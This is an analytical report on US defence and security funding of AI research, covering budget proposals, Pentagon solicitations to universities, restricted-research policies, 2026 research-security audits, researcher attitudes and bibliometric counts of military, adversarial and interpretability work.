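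Under the president's request, civilian funders would do little to make up for cuts elsewhere. Buntz (2026), in *The White House just proposed $1.5 trillion for Defense funding*, reports that the National Science Foundation's budget would fall from $8.8 billion to $4 billion and that it would lose its social science directorate. NIST, the parent agency of the American AI testing centre, would lose $993 million. The administration also proposed banning the use of federal money for publication fees, which would make it more expensive for researchers to publish in some open journals. But it requested $1.2 billion for AI supercomputers at two national laboratories. Congress rejected nearly the same civilian cuts the year before.

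Buntz points out that grant applicants can see which words the White House likes, including "national security" and "AI". More research titles might therefore mention AI and security in the next few years, even if the work itself changes very little.

### Why AI spending can rise while academic money falls

AI spending and academic research funding come from different parts of the budget. The AI money would mostly buy processors, data centres and software from companies, while universities depend on the 6.1 and 6.2 categories. The $207 million that basic research would lose is about a third of one per cent of the $58.5 billion for AI and command systems. The administration could have avoided the cut without noticeably delaying any data centre, so a shortage of money does not explain it.

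Part of the explanation is that some programmes can spend new money faster than others. The budget analyst Travis Sharp told Pflughoeft, a reporter for Aerospace America, that late-stage development is the easiest place in the research account to absorb a sudden large increase. A university cannot triple its doctoral students in a year. Sharp thought this would justify holding basic research steady, but the reduction surprised him because a growing defence budget usually benefits every kind of programme.

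The department gave another reason in its overview book. It planned to save $1.5 billion in science and technology by cutting weak or duplicate programmes and "non-defense-specific research that is likely to receive commercial funding". AI fits the last category better than almost any other field, since companies already spend far more on it than the Pentagon does. An official who accepts this argument could buy more AI and fund less AI research without contradiction.

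Defense One gives the argument some support, reporting that investment in defence start-ups is rising and that technology companies selling to both civilian and military customers spend more of their own money on research than traditional contractors do. It also cites Ukraine, which has more than a thousand defence start-ups and "very limited government help". But the same article says the Ukrainian government allocated about $20 billion to military research and development this year.

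CSIS's *Innovation Lightbulb* argues that private capital cannot replace public investment in science, especially basic research. This is the stronger position for the kinds of AI research the Pentagon has said it needs. Companies have good reasons to build better models and drones, but less reason to publish the weaknesses of their own products, study rare battlefield conditions, or release test collections such as the models from IARPA's backdoor programme. Private capital could therefore replace public funding for much of the research on using AI, but not for a good deal of the research on defending and understanding it.

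Private spending also would not replace the doctoral students whom grants support along with the research, some of whom later work for the government or its contractors. A company that does the same research in-house keeps both the findings and the staff.

### What security practitioners feared and wanted

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues surveyed 111 people for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Of these, 87% were current or former US government personnel, including civilian officials, military officers and technical specialists, with a median of ten years' service. More than 93% had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy.

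The respondents' greatest fear was misuse of AI by adversaries, which 72% placed among the top three threats to national security, followed by automated disinformation. On military uses, they worried most that AI would speed up decisions until commanders could no longer control them. They feared a nuclear accident more than a deliberate nuclear attack, and they leaned against putting AI into nuclear command systems.

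They were also worried about the technology itself. The median respondent gave a 33% chance that AI would be operating outside human control within ten years. Among those who answered both questions, 61% thought the risk of catastrophe was already at or above the level they considered acceptable. Most expected AI comparable to human general intelligence by 2032.

Respondents saw the best opportunities in cyber defence, intelligence analysis and decision support, though they expected AI to help attackers before it helped defenders. They also hoped that AI would speed up science and medicine and help detect dangerous diseases early. They wanted guardrails in every field but had little confidence that institutions could provide them.

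These answers are good evidence of what experienced people who follow AI closely think, but they do not represent the national security workforce. The respondents had mostly chosen to work on AI policy, and the survey was supported by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. According to the foreword, the sample size was meant to prevent bias, but a large sample can still be biased if its members are unrepresentative. Even if the 111 respondents had been chosen at random, the 72% figure would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points.

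The respondents said that the main obstacles to military use of AI were people's skills, the organisation of data and slow purchasing, and that the technology itself was a lesser problem. The choice of respondents does not easily explain this, because people who worry about AI have no obvious reason to say so. The result also agrees with Maven's early experience. The 2027 request put 79% of its money for AI and command systems into computing infrastructure, which addresses none of these obstacles directly.

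## What security funders ask of universities

A university researcher who wants military money usually starts with a solicitation, an agency's published call for proposals. In *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024) studied sixteen years of these calls to find out what the Defense Department asks of AI researchers. All three criticize military influence on universities. Gururaja, who also worked on the history of language research based on interviews with 26 researchers, acknowledges that the military partly funds his own work.

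The researchers began with 46,175 solicitations that a colleague had downloaded from grants.gov, the US government's grants website. Of these, 9,292 documents came from the Defense Department, and they kept the 7,187 that were PDFs, issued between late 2007 and late 2023. Dropping the Word files was most likely to lose relevant content, but most of them were templates or instructions, or repeated what was in the PDFs.

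Nobody can read that many calls closely, so the researchers used software to choose which ones to read:

1. A search engine found calls by keyword, date and agency.
2. A clustering program grouped titles that differed by only a few characters, usually the year. This identified programmes that the department reissues regularly.
3. A topic model sorted passages into 40 themes, based on which words tend to occur together.

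They then focused on three recurring programmes, all officially classed as basic research. The Vannevar Bush Faculty Fellowship funds individual professors, Minerva funds social science, and the third programme funds teams from several disciplines. They also searched DARPA's calls for "AI", which returned 101 results from 2010 to 2023, and analysed some that mentioned the battlefield.

### What the calls asked for

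Many calls for basic research named military uses. The 2024 Bush fellowship offered to fund "blue sky" research with no product in mind, but required it to relate to long-term national security needs. It suggested, for example, research that could lead to brain-machine interfaces linking soldiers with AI agents. The Army Research Office told historically Black colleges that research on lidar, which measures distance with laser light, could help aim artillery. Other calls covered both basic and applied research and made little distinction between them.

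Officials also changed their view of AI. In 2017 and 2018 they described deep learning's "crippling fragility" and doubted that a method needing so much data could control military systems. Several calls barred applicants from using deep learning. From about 2020 officials treated its spread as inevitable, though they still listed its faults. A 2020 call cited the success of self-driving cars, which were still in limited trials, but noted that tiny changes in conditions could make deep learning fail. A 2021 call predicted that autonomous systems would carry out many cyber tasks within ten years.

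Widder and colleagues call a common pattern in these documents the "one small problem" caveat. Officials praise a method, name a limitation that matters in war and ask researchers to remove it. In 2011, for example, officials complained that game theory described "emotionless geniuses" instead of ordinary people.

AI also spread into calls on other subjects. In 2016 the Bush fellowship's neuroscience topic covered helping soldiers cope with lost sleep and too much information, and brain-machine interfaces for people recovering from brain injuries. In later years officials mostly wanted ideas from the brain for improving AI, and interfaces to connect soldiers to it. By 2024 the applied mathematics and materials science topics stressed AI too. Control theory and then network science had been fashionable in much the same way.

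### Whether "basic research" hides a military purpose

Widder and colleagues argue that the military and AI researchers recruit each other, which they call "mutual enlistment". Researchers have to present their questions as military problems to win a grant, and officials take their ideas of what is possible from the latest academic work. The label "basic research" makes researchers comfortable with this by letting them think of their work as unconnected to killing. Widder and colleagues conclude that researchers who take the money are implicated in American military power and should face the moral questions it raises.

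There is good evidence that funders and academics influence each other. One study found that new techniques appeared in calls soon after they became prominent in academic work. Officials revising a 2013 Minerva call even changed "belief formation" to "belief propagation", the name of an algorithm then in fashion. Outside that study, a statistician's suggestion helped shape DARPA's call for Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ).

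The claim that the label hides a military purpose is weaker, because the calls state that purpose openly to every applicant. Students and readers of the finished paper may not see it, and researchers may prefer not to think about it, but Widder and colleagues did not interview grant holders for this study. They also read calls, not awards, and acknowledge that studying the contracts would deepen their work.

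A military example in a call for proposals may have little effect on the research. Officials have had a reason to write down a military use for everything they fund since the Mansfield Amendment of 1969, so they may mention artillery to satisfy a lawyer or a budget office. The AIQ call, for example, led to a paper whose abstract does not mention the military.

Widder and colleagues call their analysis indicative and chose not to count how often each idea appeared. The evidence for a turn around 2020 therefore comes from quotations from a few programmes, though anyone with the same files could check for the turn by counting how many AI funding calls mention fragility each year. A simpler explanation for the change of tone is that deep learning improved. The 2021 forecast about cyber tasks now looks cautious, since by 2025 systems in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge were finding and patching flaws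 without human help.

### The case for taking the money

Much of the argument about military funding has taken place at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. The local newsroom PublicSource reports that the university spent nearly $200 million of Defense Department money on research in fiscal year 2022, about 43% of its research spending. ArcaMax gives a 2024 figure of $214 million, but that is about 60% of the university's federal money, not of all its research spending, so the two percentages can't be compared.

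Most of the money goes to the Software Engineering Institute, a research centre that the department sponsors and that also took part in IARPA's TrojAI programme. PublicSource found that the institute's awards are worth more than $1 billion over several years. The university's 89 active defence grants were worth about $121 million. The department paid for tools to recognise threats and increase a soldier's "lethality and survivability" (more than $13 million), but also for a portable artificial lung ($8.6 million) and a study of network optimisation ($780,000).

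Emelia Probasco, a veteran who works at Georgetown's CSET, defended security funding of university research, saying much of it is "far removed" from weapons and supports health care, cybersecurity and basic research. She also thinks a democracy is better off if university researchers take part in this work, because they gather evidence and disagree in public. The public tools and test collections from DARPA's GARD and IARPA's TrojAI support her case.

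Michael Klare, a retired professor of peace studies, objected that money for military research does nothing for climate change or poverty. This criticism applies better to Congress than to professors, because if a professor refuses a grant, the agency will usually fund someone else's military research.

Illah Nourbakhsh, a Carnegie Mellon roboticist, declines defence money because he would rather invent things he hopes people will use than things he hopes nobody will need. But he opposes a university rule against accepting it. He also says many colleagues cannot afford to refuse, since they have to raise their own research funds. So the university's reply to critics, that faculty choose whether to seek the money, is only partly convincing.

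### Open, restricted and classified research

The case for military funding is strongest when anyone can read and check the results. Since 1985, US policy has been that research scientists would ordinarily publish stays open, and that the government should classify results if it needs to control them. Before that, agencies had proposed limits on publication even in many contracts unrelated to defence, according to The Harvard Crimson's *US Reverses Policy on Research Rules* (1985). Harvard and many other universities refused all contracts with such limits, although government contracts paid for about a fifth of Harvard's operating budget.

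Universities differ in the exceptions they allow. Under its *Classified or Sensitive Research* policy, the University of Louisville typically declines limits on publication. It may accept them if, among other conditions, the work has academic merit and either the restricted results are a small part of the project or the sponsor lets researchers publish the rest. The University System of New Hampshire's *Classified Work* policy bans classified research on campus, though staff may consult elsewhere in their own time.

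Carnegie Mellon allows restricted research but keeps it apart from its academic departments. Its *Policy on Restricted Research* (1988) defines restricted research as anything classified, plus any project whose sponsor can delay publication by more than six months. A company that wants seven months to file a patent therefore has to sponsor the work in a separate unit, such as the Software Engineering Institute. Widder and colleagues report that departments can do restricted research by exception, but under the written policy it is "not permitted" there, and there is room for judgment only where it is unclear how the rules apply.

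The policy also requires professors who want to do restricted research to work as consultants to the separate units or take formal leave from their departments. They cannot use unpublished restricted work to win promotion, and students cannot use it to earn a degree. A sponsor may delay a student's paper for no more than 30 days, to remove the sponsor's own confidential information.

These rules protect openness, and do not judge what the research is for. Students who protested against military work in 2018 learned that the provost's office checked where classified research took place but not whether it was moral, according to PublicSource's *Whose drone is this?*

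Some AI researchers expect the rules to tighten. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) warns that governments may impose publication blackouts and travel restrictions because civilian AI is easily turned to military use. The research team includes Harvard scientists and a researcher at the US Army War College. Their example of a university laboratory coming under classification rules is hypothetical, and the restrictions they describe as already in place apply to exports of AI hardware. In 2026 the Defense Department put more effort into controlling whom researchers work with than what they publish.

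### Research security and the 2026 audits

Research security means the rules and checks meant to stop foreign governments from acquiring or influencing publicly funded research. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of DoD Policies and Procedures to Protect National Security Academic Research* (2025) gave the Pentagon good reason to think its own checks were poor. According to Military Times' *After watchdog slams understaffing, AI to vet Pentagon-backed professors' China ties* (2026), two people were overseeing more than 27,000 research awards. About 80% of the Air Force transactions the inspectors sampled lacked documents that could reveal problematic relationships. Republicans on a House committee then reported about 1,400 Pentagon-funded papers with Chinese partners.

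The department tightened its rules in January 2026. The Department of War (2026) sets out how officials should treat a proposal after looking into its lead researchers:

| What officials find | What happens |
|---|---|
| A lead researcher now takes part in a foreign talent programme that US law defines as malign | No award |
| The project involves a partner on a prohibited list | No award |
| A lead researcher had money from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea in the past five years | Award possible, with safeguards |
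| A co-author from the past five years works for an institution now on a prohibited list | Award possible, with safeguards |
| None of these or similar problems | No safeguards needed |

A malign programme might, for example, pay a researcher to pass on unpublished results or conceal a foreign post. Under the rules, co-writing a paper with someone abroad is not by itself a reason to refuse funding. But the number of lists that officials check rose from four to 13 in a year, according to Hogan Lovells' *Department of War updates its research security decision matrix*, so more researchers will need safeguards.

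In the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2025 Lists Published in Response to Section 1286*, the list that matters most to universities names 130 institutions, most of them Chinese and the rest Russian or Iranian. They include military academies and large civilian universities such as Fudan, Shanghai Jiao Tong and Moscow State. At Tsinghua University, one of China's leading centres of AI research, the list names only a centre for security and strategy.

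The rule can also apply to old work. The department added Shandong University to its list in July 2026, so an American who wrote a paper with a colleague there in 2023, when doing so was not a problem, may now need safeguards to win a new grant.

In August 2026 the Department of War ordered 30 universities to review their ties with listed institutions and with successors to the Confucius Institutes, which teach Chinese language and culture. The universities had about two weeks, until 31 August, to report or risk losing their eligibility for federal research money. An official said the 30 included Harvard, MIT and Johns Hopkins, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon orders audit of 30 universities' partnerships with foreign institutions* (2026). In October the department announced that the audits had led to more than 80 "termination-related actions" and that all 30 universities had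 dealt with the relationships it identified. It praised seven for acting quickly, according to Military Times' *Academic institutions sever foreign research ties to comply with Pentagon order* (2026).

The eighty actions average fewer than three per university. The department did not describe them or say whether any of the partnerships had leaked anything, so outsiders cannot judge how much they improved security. Some of the universities also ended ties with institutions that were not on the list.

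Virginia Tech decided in 2025 to close its joint undergraduate programme with Xidian University in China, but planned to let enrolled students continue until 2029. The programme will now close after the current academic year, according to The Korea Times' *US colleges scale back cooperation with Chinese institutions after Pentagon's push* (2026), and it is unclear what will happen to the students. The Pentagon's list names defence laboratories for radar and antennas at Xidian, so the security concern has some basis, but undergraduate teaching is very different from that laboratory work.

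Pressure also reached less prominent universities. Southern Illinois University Carbondale saw no need to cut its ties with Chinese institutions but ended an agreement with Shenyang Aerospace University when the Pentagon insisted. Drake University in Iowa said the government had raised concerns about its joint degree with Qingdao University, which was not on the list.

Sarah Spreitzer of the American Council on Education, which represents university presidents, objected to the suggestion of wrongdoing. The council had helped develop the first version of the list, and she said most of the council's members had since moved away from research partnerships with the institutions on it. She worried that the government would blame universities for partnerships that predated the list.

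Undisclosed affiliations are a better-documented problem than open partnerships. In August 2026 Ohio State University agreed to pay $2.1 million to settle civil allegations that it had not disclosed employees' Chinese affiliations on NASA and National Science Foundation projects. Stricter checks on what researchers disclose address this problem directly, while ending a publicly known joint degree does not.

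### Screening researchers with AI

The January 2026 rules also require officials to check, every year, all awards that have safeguards and at least 25% of the others. A quarter of 27,000 awards is 6,750, too many for a handful of people to check. AIP's *The Week of Jan 12, 2026* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's research chief, Emil Michael, ordered staff to develop automated vetting to help. Other agencies have begun to use such tools. The Vanguard USA's *DOT AI screens research grants for China, Russia links* reports that the Transportation Department uses AI to look for applicants' links to Chinese Communist Party leaders and Russian oligarchs, including money that passes through several layers of investment funds.

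Software is well suited to comparing thousands of names with 13 lists, but judging a relationship is harder. The House committee used AI tools for part of its report on Chinese partners, and university representatives found mistakes in the report. The committee named a state-backed laboratory in Wuhan as the sponsor of nine essays, but the laboratory had supported only one, which had no American authors or federal funding. The committee also treated a Chinese paper as Pentagon-funded because the paper mentioned other work the Pentagon had funded.

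Two mistakes are too few to establish an error rate, and the Pentagon does not disclose the criteria it uses to assess threats. But even an accurate system would produce many false alarms when few awards have a real problem. For example, if 1% of the 27,000 awards do and the software classifies 95% of awards correctly, about five in six of its alerts will be false. Officials would have to investigate each alert before acting on it.

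Universities fear a repeat of the China Initiative, under which the first Trump administration charged dozens of scientists of Chinese descent, then dropped nearly all the charges. About 30% of its 77 cases concerned academics accused of hiding Chinese partners or funding, but often the rules had not required them to disclose these ties, or the ties did not exist. Toby Smith of the Association of American Universities said that investigators had treated co-authorship as proof of direct contact and past ties as current ones, and that AI trained on publication records could reproduce these assumptions.

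Some supporters of strict screening share part of this concern. Jeffrey Stoff, a former intelligence analyst who resigned in frustration over weak research security, would use AI to compare names with lists but wants people to check the results. The Pentagon says it uses these tools to add to human expertise, so the disagreement is mostly about whether it will employ enough people who know Chinese and understand the rules.

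Nobody has measured how much research security policies harm science. At a workshop described in the National Academies' *Assessing Research Security Efforts in Higher Education* (2025), Jason Day of the Defense Department said the effects of these policies urgently needed to be understood. The potential harm is greatest in AI because so many of its researchers are Chinese. Among NeurIPS authors educated in China, about 30% were still in the country in 2019 and 68% in 2025. The latest rules did not cause most of that rise, which came before 2022, but they may make it harder to reverse.

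On current evidence, the Pentagon's strongest case is for checking disclosures and keeping listed defence laboratories out of projects it funds. Its case for ending teaching programmes and partnerships with unlisted institutions is much weaker, because it has not shown any gain from ending them.

### Whether AI researchers will take the money

Researchers' objections depend heavily on what the money is for. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey, conducted in September and October 2019, of people who had published at two leading AI conferences. Of the 3,030 people contacted, 524 answered at least part of it. Asked about other researchers working on military uses of AI, 58% strongly opposed work on lethal autonomous weapons, but only 6% strongly opposed work on military logistics. If their own organisation decided to build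 such weapons, 31% said they would resign or threaten to, and 25% said they would speak out publicly.

Respondents also had little trust in the armed forces. On a scale from 0 to 3, those working in the United States rated their trust in the American military to develop AI in the public interest at 0.73 on average, compared with 1.56 among the American public.

In 2020, CSET reported milder views among 160 American AI professionals in industry. About 38% felt positive about working on AI projects funded by the Defense Department, nearly 40% were neutral and less than a quarter were negative. A sample of this size has a margin of error of about eight percentage points. The two surveys are compatible, because CSET asked about defence projects in general and the other survey asked about weapons.

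The CSET respondents were also more willing to take part if the money paid only for basic research. This suggests that the "basic research" label makes military money easier to accept, which is some of the evidence that Widder and colleagues' own study lacks. But respondents may have had good reason to care about the difference, since basic research is easier to publish and further from use in war.

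People may also act differently from how they say they would in a survey. Far more Google employees signed the 2018 letter against Project Maven than resigned. This is a reason to doubt the 31% figure, though not a direct test of it, because Maven was not an autonomous weapon.

*Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 129 computer science students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States about their job searches. The survey asked whether they minded their work being used for military purposes, and it asked those who expressed strong concern but wanted to work for a company with military contracts, such as Alphabet or Amazon, to explain. Most respondents cared more about pay, location and workplace culture than about ethical issues. One would take an internship "from Satan" to escape homelessness, and many justified their choices by saying that they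 needed the money or that unethical employers were impossible to avoid.

The sample is small, and Abdalla and colleagues say it does not represent all students. They asked about jobs, not grants, though a professor who must raise money to keep a laboratory open faces a similar choice. There is little research on companies either. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025) found only one recent study of how much ethical concerns affect AI firms' willingness to work with the Pentagon.

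Campus protests have continued but have not obviously reduced the funding. Students and faculty at Carnegie Mellon objected in 2019 when the Army brought its AI task force and $72 million for AI research to the university, according to the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2019). Dozens of activists rallied there in February 2024, during the war in Gaza. *Inside UC Irvine's growing ties to defense-funded research* (2026), published that March in the University of California, Irvine's student newspaper, New University, criticised the growth of defence-funded research on semiconductors, surveillance and aerospace and complained that the projects were largely invisible to students, although public money paid for them.

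## How much research there is and who paid for it

The amount of national security research on AI depends on what one counts. A search for papers that mention both AI and the military finds a few hundred, while a count of everything published by people at Defense Department institutions exceeds a hundred thousand papers, on subjects including solar wind and cancer treatment.

The smallest count comes from a May 2019 search of Web of Science, a large database of academic publications. It returned 100 publications, although the abstract of the resulting review says 94. Of the 100, 96 came up under "military" and four under "national security" or "national defense". The earliest dated from 1991, 35 years after the Air Force paid for the Logic Theorist. The search probably missed earlier work because researchers described it as research on logic, speech or translation and had no reason to mention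 the military.

For *Military Applications of Machine Learning* (2022), Galán, Carrasco and LaTorre searched the same database for "machine learning" together with words beginning with "military". They found 525 documents up to the end of 2021, with most of the growth after 2015. Some had little connection to fighting or intelligence. Web of Science classed 19 as psychiatry and 11 as surgery, and one of the main themes was using machine learning to predict post-traumatic stress in soldiers and veterans. The search would also miss a paper from DARPA's GARD programme about altered stop signs if the paper did not use the word "military".

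Probasco and Toney (2024), in *A Quantitative Assessment of Department of Defense S&T Publication Collaborations*, searched by institution instead of by words. They looked in OpenAlex, a free database of academic literature, for authors at the department's laboratories, hospitals and academies and at the research centres it sponsors, and found 136,008 papers on all subjects from 2000 to 2021. Military health institutions published more of them than any service except the Air Force, probably because medical results are less sensitive and doctors at teaching hospitals have good reason to publish.

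This count leaves out papers by university researchers who had Defense Department money but no co-author at one of its institutions, because OpenAlex has too little information about funding to identify those papers. The count therefore misses most of the university work that DARPA supports.

Affiliations are also an imprecise guide to which papers are defence research. Researchers at a defence-sponsored centre within the Stevens Institute of Technology usually give only the institute's name. A search for that name returned more than 10,000 papers, of which about 400 came from the centre. Probasco and Toney excluded the institute and so missed those 400. They included the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, which works mostly for the Defense Department, although some of its papers come from NASA work.

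The largest of these counts is about 1,400 times the smallest. Neither shows how many AI papers defence money has paid for, which would be the most useful number. Probasco and Toney suggest that later studies use records of grants and contracts as well as papers.

### American grants for AI

In *Spurring Science*, Schoeberl and Dohmen (2023) counted US government grants for AI research. They collected 235,692 grants that started between January 2017 and May 2023 from Dimensions, a commercial database that gathers grant records from public websites and uses software to assign each grant to a field of research. They counted a grant as AI if its field was "Artificial Intelligence and Image Processing", and they checked a random sample of 200 grants by hand. They found 19,459 AI grants, or 8.3% of the total.

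Defence agencies devoted a much larger share of their grants to AI than civilian agencies did:

| Agency | AI grants | AI's share of the agency's grants |
|---|---|---|
| National Science Foundation | 8,800 | 13% |
| Navy | 2,300 | 28% |
| National Institutes of Health | 2,000 | 2% |
| Army and Air Force | not given here | about a quarter each |
| DARPA | not given here | more than 30% |

The National Science Foundation still awarded about 45% of all the AI grants, nearly four times as many as the Navy, because it awards so many grants of every kind. Defence agencies therefore fund less than half of the AI research that Washington supports through grants.

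AI's share of grants did not grow from 2017 to 2022, even as officials talked about AI more and the government launched the Pentagon's first AI strategy, DARPA's AI Next campaign and the national commission on AI. Agencies awarded about 3,200 AI grants a year, consistently 8–9% of the total, and AI's share of grant money stayed at about 8%.

The share may have stayed flat because the extra money took other forms. Widder and colleagues note that American defence spending on AI nearly tripled from 2022 to 2023. Contracts and "other transactions", which are not in the grant data, probably account for much of that. The software may also have missed some of the growth. If a biologist uses a neural network to study proteins, Dimensions may file the grant under biology. The flat share is good evidence that agencies did not shift their grants towards AI as a field, but weaker evidence that researchers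 did not use AI more.

The data end six months after ChatGPT's release, too early to show how agencies responded to it. Later budgets are only indirect evidence and are mixed, with growth at DARPA and cuts to the Army's AI research.

Companies received 23% of AI grants, compared with 6% of grants in all other fields. AI also made up 23% of grants to companies. The two shares match because companies received about 21,000 grants, close to the total number of AI grants.

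Schoeberl and Dohmen found information on 61% of the companies, and 78% of those had 100 employees or fewer. Defence agencies were especially likely to give their AI grants to companies, though these were often smaller than their grants to universities and others. Many were probably awards from the government's research programmes for small businesses. In a count of grants, such an award is equal to several years' funding for a university team, though the two are likely to produce very different numbers of papers.

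### Who pays for papers at leading AI conferences

Most of the important AI research appears at conferences. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) examined 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 2018 and 2022. It used Scopus, a commercial database that takes funders' names mainly from papers' acknowledgements.

| Funder acknowledged | Papers | Share | Median citations |
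|---|---|---|---|
| Public or non-profit body | 25,190 | 51% | 44 |
| Company | 4,801 | 10% | 86 |
| None | 19,820 | 40% | 10 |

Public money supported about five times as many of these papers as company money did. Companies' share rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. The title refers to Big Tech, but the researchers counted any funder that was neither public nor non-profit as a company. The differences in citations do not show that funding improves papers, since funders also choose strong teams.

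The 40% of papers with no acknowledged funder still cost money to produce. A company's researchers may see no need to thank their employer, and a professor may work on a university salary. Companies also provide computing power, data and models, which a list of funders may not show. Gnewuch and Ruas therefore treat their figures as a lower bound. They also had to leave out NeurIPS because their version of Scopus did not include it.

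The table does not show how much of the public money came from defence or intelligence agencies. Gnewuch and Ruas name the three most frequent funders in a wider set that includes papers citing or cited by the conference papers: the European Union's Horizon 2020 programme, a British research council and the German Research Foundation. None is a defence agency, but the list may be misleading. It has no Chinese funder, which is surprising given how much AI research comes from China. Databases often record one funder under several names, which would lower its rank. Probasco and Toney found the same problem with institutions, with the Naval Research Laboratory listed under at least four names.

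*The Social Responsibility of Game AI* (2021) describes a smaller survey that did look for military links. It covered five years of papers at two conferences on AI in games and found 28 with military funding or a co-author from a military organisation. The true number is probably higher, because most of the papers did not state who funded them. An AI system that plans in a simulated battle has obvious uses for an army.

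### Output by aim

Counts exist for each of the three aims of national security research on AI, but they come from different sources:

| Aim | What the search counted | Period | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using AI | Machine learning and the military, in Web of Science | Up to 2021 | 525 |
| Defending against AI | Adversarial machine learning, in English | 2019–2024 | About 33,000 |
| Understanding AI | Interpretability, at three leading conferences | 2019 to mid-2026 | 657 |

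The table shows sixty times as much research on attacks on AI as on military uses of it, mostly because of how the research is named. "Adversarial machine learning" is a recognised field with its own vocabulary, while research that helps an army use AI is usually called object detection, robot navigation or planning. Armed forces also keep much of this military research secret. Research on military uses probably gets more money than research on attacks, at least in the United States, judging by CSET's study of the 2020 defence budget.

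The figure for adversarial machine learning is the newest. In April 2023, Musser and colleagues wrote that by some counts the field made up less than 1% of academic AI research. In *Adversarial machine learning*, the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at CSET, later counted 8,984 articles from 2019 to 2024 with an author in China, 27% of the world total, and 6,064 with an author in the United States, or 18%. Both percentages imply a world total of about 33,000 articles.

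This would be 1% of AI research only if researchers had published more than three million AI articles in those six years. Most estimates are a few hundred thousand AI papers a year, so the share is probably now above 1%, though definitions of both fields vary too much for an exact figure.

The field has also moved towards China. Between 2019 and 2024, the annual number of papers with a Chinese author rose by 105%, while the number with an American author fell by 9%, even though DARPA and IARPA were paying for GARD and TrojAI during most of this period. But two programmes could not determine a whole country's output, and some American work may have moved into companies or been published under newer labels such as "red-teaming".

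Research on understanding AI has grown fastest at the main machine-learning conferences. Using titles and abstracts, a language model classified 2,328 (4.2%) of the 55,794 papers accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS between 2019 and mid-2026 as AI safety. The share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026. Interpretability was the largest topic, with 657 papers, and overtook work on resisting attacks in 2023. Resisting attacks accounted for 298 papers and red-teaming for 286, together about 1% of all accepted papers.

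These numbers leave out much of the research on explaining AI. The classifier put general methods for explaining models in a separate group, so much of what DARPA's Explainable AI programme supported would probably not count as safety. The classifier found only 55 papers on testing models for dangerous abilities. Such testing is the main work of the British and American government institutes, but they often publish the results in reports instead of at conferences.

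Private donors are easier to find in this literature than governments. Open Philanthropy, an American charitable funder, appears in the acknowledgements of 120 of the safety papers, and no other philanthropic funder appears in more than ten. The search used a chosen list of safety organisations and their funders, so it does not show how many of the papers received military or intelligence funding.

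### Attack papers and defence papers

Much of the research that counts as defending AI describes ways to attack it. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (Zhang, 2026) classified the papers cited in 16 reviews of AI security and privacy as attack, defence or neither, according to their main contribution. After removing duplicates, it counted 644 attack papers and 518 defence papers, a ratio of 1.24 to 1.

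The imbalance varied with where researchers published. Computer security conferences had 2.1 attack papers for every defence paper, and AI conferences had 1.12. NeurIPS and ICML had slightly more defence papers than attack papers, while the computer vision conference CVPR had more than four attack papers for each defence paper. Attack papers began to outnumber defence papers around 2016, and the gap was widest in 2021. It has narrowed since, but Zhang warns that reviews take years to write and so cite few recent papers.

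Zhang also counted the attack and defence papers cited in 21 other surveys, and could calculate a ratio for 15 of them. The average was 2.15 attack papers per defence paper, but averaging ratios exaggerates the imbalance. If one survey cites twice as many attack papers as defence papers and another does the reverse, the two balance out, yet their average ratio is 1.25. On average the surveys cited 42 attack papers and 29 defence papers, a ratio of about 1.4.

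The main result depends heavily on one review of black-box attacks, in which the attacker can query a model but not see inside it. The review cites 34.4 attack papers for every defence paper. In whole numbers, that means at least 172 attack papers and five defence papers, an excess of 167. The excess across all 16 reviews is only 126, so without this review the collection might show no excess of attacks, although other reviews may cite some of the same papers. In Zhang's favour, 11 of the 16 reviews cite more attacks than defences. But the most lopsided of these are about particular kinds of attack, and the reviews that lean the other way are about particular kinds of defence, so the balance partly reflects which subjects reviewers chose.

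Zhang's explanation for the imbalance is stronger than the count. An attack succeeds if it breaks one model once, while people expect a defence to work on many models and against attackers who adapt to it. The 2018 study of hidden gradients showed how quickly a published defence can stop being useful. Defences can also be expensive to build into products, and companies may keep working ones secret. In that case, published research would understate how many defences companies use.

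There is also a case for the present balance between research on attacks and research on defences. If nobody yet knows how AI systems fail, finding the failures is a sensible first step, and a good attack is the best test of a defence. That argument is weaker when the attacks are unrealistic, as Musser and colleagues suspected many were. They wanted researchers to work more closely with cybersecurity specialists to find the threats that matter.

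If Zhang is right about the incentives, security agencies can reward defensive work in a way that ordinary academic competition does not. IARPA's TrojAI programme, for example, rewarded teams for finding and removing backdoors rather than inventing new attacks.

### China, the United States and the uses of rankings

China now publishes more AI research than any other country. Hung (2025), in *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025*, gives these shares of the world total, in per cent:

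| | 2000 | 2010 | 2015 | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 4.9 | 28.7 | 17.0 | 20.6 | 35.9 |
| United States | 27.6 | 14.9 | 15.6 | 18.5 | 12.0 |
| European Union | 29.5 | 23.0 | 23.2 | 17.3 | 12.4 |

The figures divide the credit for each paper equally among its authors, so a paper with four authors working in the United States, one in China and one in France counts as four-sixths of a paper for the United States and one-sixth each for China and France. The 2025 figures are provisional. China's fall between 2010 and 2015 may be due more to changes in the database's coverage than to Chinese research, which was growing in most respects.

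A larger problem is that only about 51% of the AI papers in the data have a known affiliation. If that proportion holds for 2025, about 18% of all AI papers are credited to China and another 49% have no known affiliation, so China's true share could in principle be anywhere from 18% to 67%. Neither extreme is likely, but a difference of a few points between the United States and the European Union means very little.

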